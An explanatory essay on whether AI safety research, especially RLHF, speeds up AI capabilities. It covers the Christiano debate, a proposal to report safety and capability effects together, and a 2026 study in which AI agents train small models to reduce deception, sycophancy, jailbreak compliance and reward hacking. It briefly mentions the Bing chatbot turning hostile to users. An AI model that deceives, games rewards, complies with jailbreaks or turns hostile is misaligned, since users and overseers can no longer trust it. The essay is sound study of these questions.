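Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have implemented the simple solutions. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. On the downsides, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what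 models could do and made later change more abrupt. Christiano guessed that all of their own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but accepted it once the critic explained that total investment in 2023 might be $200–500 billion, which makes the increase 2–5%.

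They still disagreed about what it meant. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go more directly towards general AI and that Google and Microsoft had begun to race. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. These numbers are informed guesses at best, and Christiano's estimate of a few days can't be compared with them directly because it covers one person's work.

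#### Imitation against RLHF

Much of the dispute depends on whether OpenAI could have built a successful ChatGPT without RLHF. Two OpenAI models offer a partial test. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had written or rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter who had tried text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI said its models might use different training data even when the training method was the same.

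Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became hostile to users in February 2023. The critic thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that imitation alone could not produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The case is weak evidence because the claim that Microsoft did not use RLHF was speculation by outsiders.

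Sydney's behavior suggests one reason standard tests may understate RLHF's commercial value. Average scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a company may care more about the chatbot's worst answers than its typical ones. If RLHF mainly prevents bad answers, its safety and commercial benefits are largely the same.

#### Would others have done it anyway?

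The earlier literature supports Christiano here. The 2017 paper cites work on learning from people's preferences that goes back at least to 2012, and Ouyang and colleagues list researchers who had used human feedback for translation as early as 2016. Someone would very likely have combined these ideas with large language models anyway.

The critic's best evidence is that no laboratory focused on capabilities set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic did, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good in any case. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his team's example doesn't show what people outside the safety community would have done.

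Other researchers did make models follow instructions in a different way, by fine-tuning them on large collections of existing language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested two such collections, FLAN and T0, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT's answers beat those of a baseline trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the models trained on FLAN and T0. These alternatives were therefore not close substitutes in 2022, although the test may have favored InstructGPT because many of its training prompts also came from OpenAI's customers.

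Another commenter tried to use the counterfactual argument against Christiano, saying that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a great deal. That is right, but it applies to the downsides as much as to the benefits. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, the spillover is two years of more useful models and the investment they attracted, and the benefit is a two-year head start on the alignment problems that come after RLHF.

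Christiano conceded that the head start was worth less than expected. Most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with models the size of GPT-3, and Christiano had underestimated the model size it would need by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. This seems a stronger objection than the one about investment, because it doesn't depend on guessing how much money ChatGPT attracted.

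### Other transfers, in both directions

Process supervision may be a second case of spillover. When a model learns to judge solutions to maths problems, the usual method rewards it for predicting whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, people check every step of the reasoning instead, so a lucky answer with faulty reasoning no longer counts as good. Davidson and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher under the usual method, so they estimate the compute-equivalent gain as

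200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

This assumes that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, an assumption they could check against only two data points. They also don't present process supervision as safety research. It belongs here only because alignment researchers also want to train models on reasoning that people have approved, not just on results.

Transfers from capabilities to safety are easier to find. InstructGPT needed GPT-3 and PPO. Replying to another commenter, Christiano pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers doing ordinary language work, and that the idea of pretraining it on large amounts of text had no connection with alignment either. The failed 2017 prototype used an older design. Hendrycks and Mazeika give further examples. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust, and an agent with a better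 model of the world is more capable and may also cause fewer unintended side effects.

A citation study could easily find more citations from safety papers to capabilities papers than in the other direction. That would show how much safety research depends on capabilities research, but a single transfer from safety to capabilities, such as RLHF, could still matter more than hundreds of routine citations.

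### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers should measure spillovers when they present a safety method, so that nobody has to reconstruct them years later. They should report the method's effect on both a safety goal and a measure that tracks general capability, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images or scores in Atari games. Under this proposal, a method deserves credit for safety if it improves safety by more than general progress would have by default. More cautious researchers could aim for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

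Their example is anomaly detection. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it by default, but some methods detect anomalies better than the classifier's accuracy would predict.

The trend across models makes it possible to put a number on this. In an invented example, safety scores rise by 8 points for each unit of general capability. A new method raises a model's safety score by 6 points and its capability by 0.5 units. The trend predicts 8 × 0.5 = 4 points of that, so the residual, the part that capability doesn't predict, is

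6 − 4 = 2 points.

The spillover is the 0.5 units of capability, and the residual is the safety gain left after accounting for the spillover. The next table adds two methods with the same effect on safety.

| Method | Change in safety | Change in capability | Predicted change in safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +0.5 | +4 | +2 |
| B | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| C | +6 | −0.5 | −4 | +10 |

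Method C has the best residual only because it damaged the model. Ranking methods by the residual alone would reward researchers for making models worse, so papers need to report the changes in safety and capability as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" loosely. A literal ratio would be undefined for method B because it would require dividing by zero.

The residual is also sensitive to the slope of the trend. If the slope is uncertain by 3 points either way, method A's residual could be from 0.5 to 3.5, and with a slope of 12 it would be zero. The slope may well be too steep, because developers of more capable models often do more safety work. In that case, some gains from safety research would be attributed to capability.

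Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. This objection is close to Christiano's defence of RLHF. They answer that many neglected safety problems don't require advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable systems. Christiano's experience with follow-up work that needed much larger models supports their answer. It is less convincing for a technique like RLHF, where the safety method and the useful product are almost the same.

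### Automated researchers and the cost of their methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured both effects for many methods. They had AI agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and building on each other's results. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

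The safety score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the agents tried to improve together, and another that they never saw. On the unseen benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also tested general capability, and rejected any method that clearly reduced it.

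| Capability benchmark | What it tests | Results of the ten reported methods |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | Unchanged or higher for eight |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Unchanged or higher for seven, but 10.0 points lower for reward hacking |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Lower for all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five |

The models' general capabilities mostly stayed the same or got worse, so the safety gains can't be a side effect of greater capability. By this measure there was little or no spillover, and the models got worse at following instructions, the ability that RLHF had improved most in 2022.

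The capability check was too weak to catch this. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, which requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would require a drop of only about 8 or 9 points (the same thresholds divided by √2), and all five large IFEval drops exceed that. Both versions of each model also answered the same 200 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably have detected even smaller losses.

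The check still changed which methods won. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and tested them the same way. Some of these ideas improved safety but scored zero because they failed the capability check. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated method, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

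Testing the trained models can't detect every spillover from this work. The agents improve models' scores on whatever benchmarks they are given, and a developer could give them coding or mathematics benchmarks instead. If the same system worked as well on those, the main contribution to capabilities would be the automated research process, which the study's before-and-after scores don't measure.
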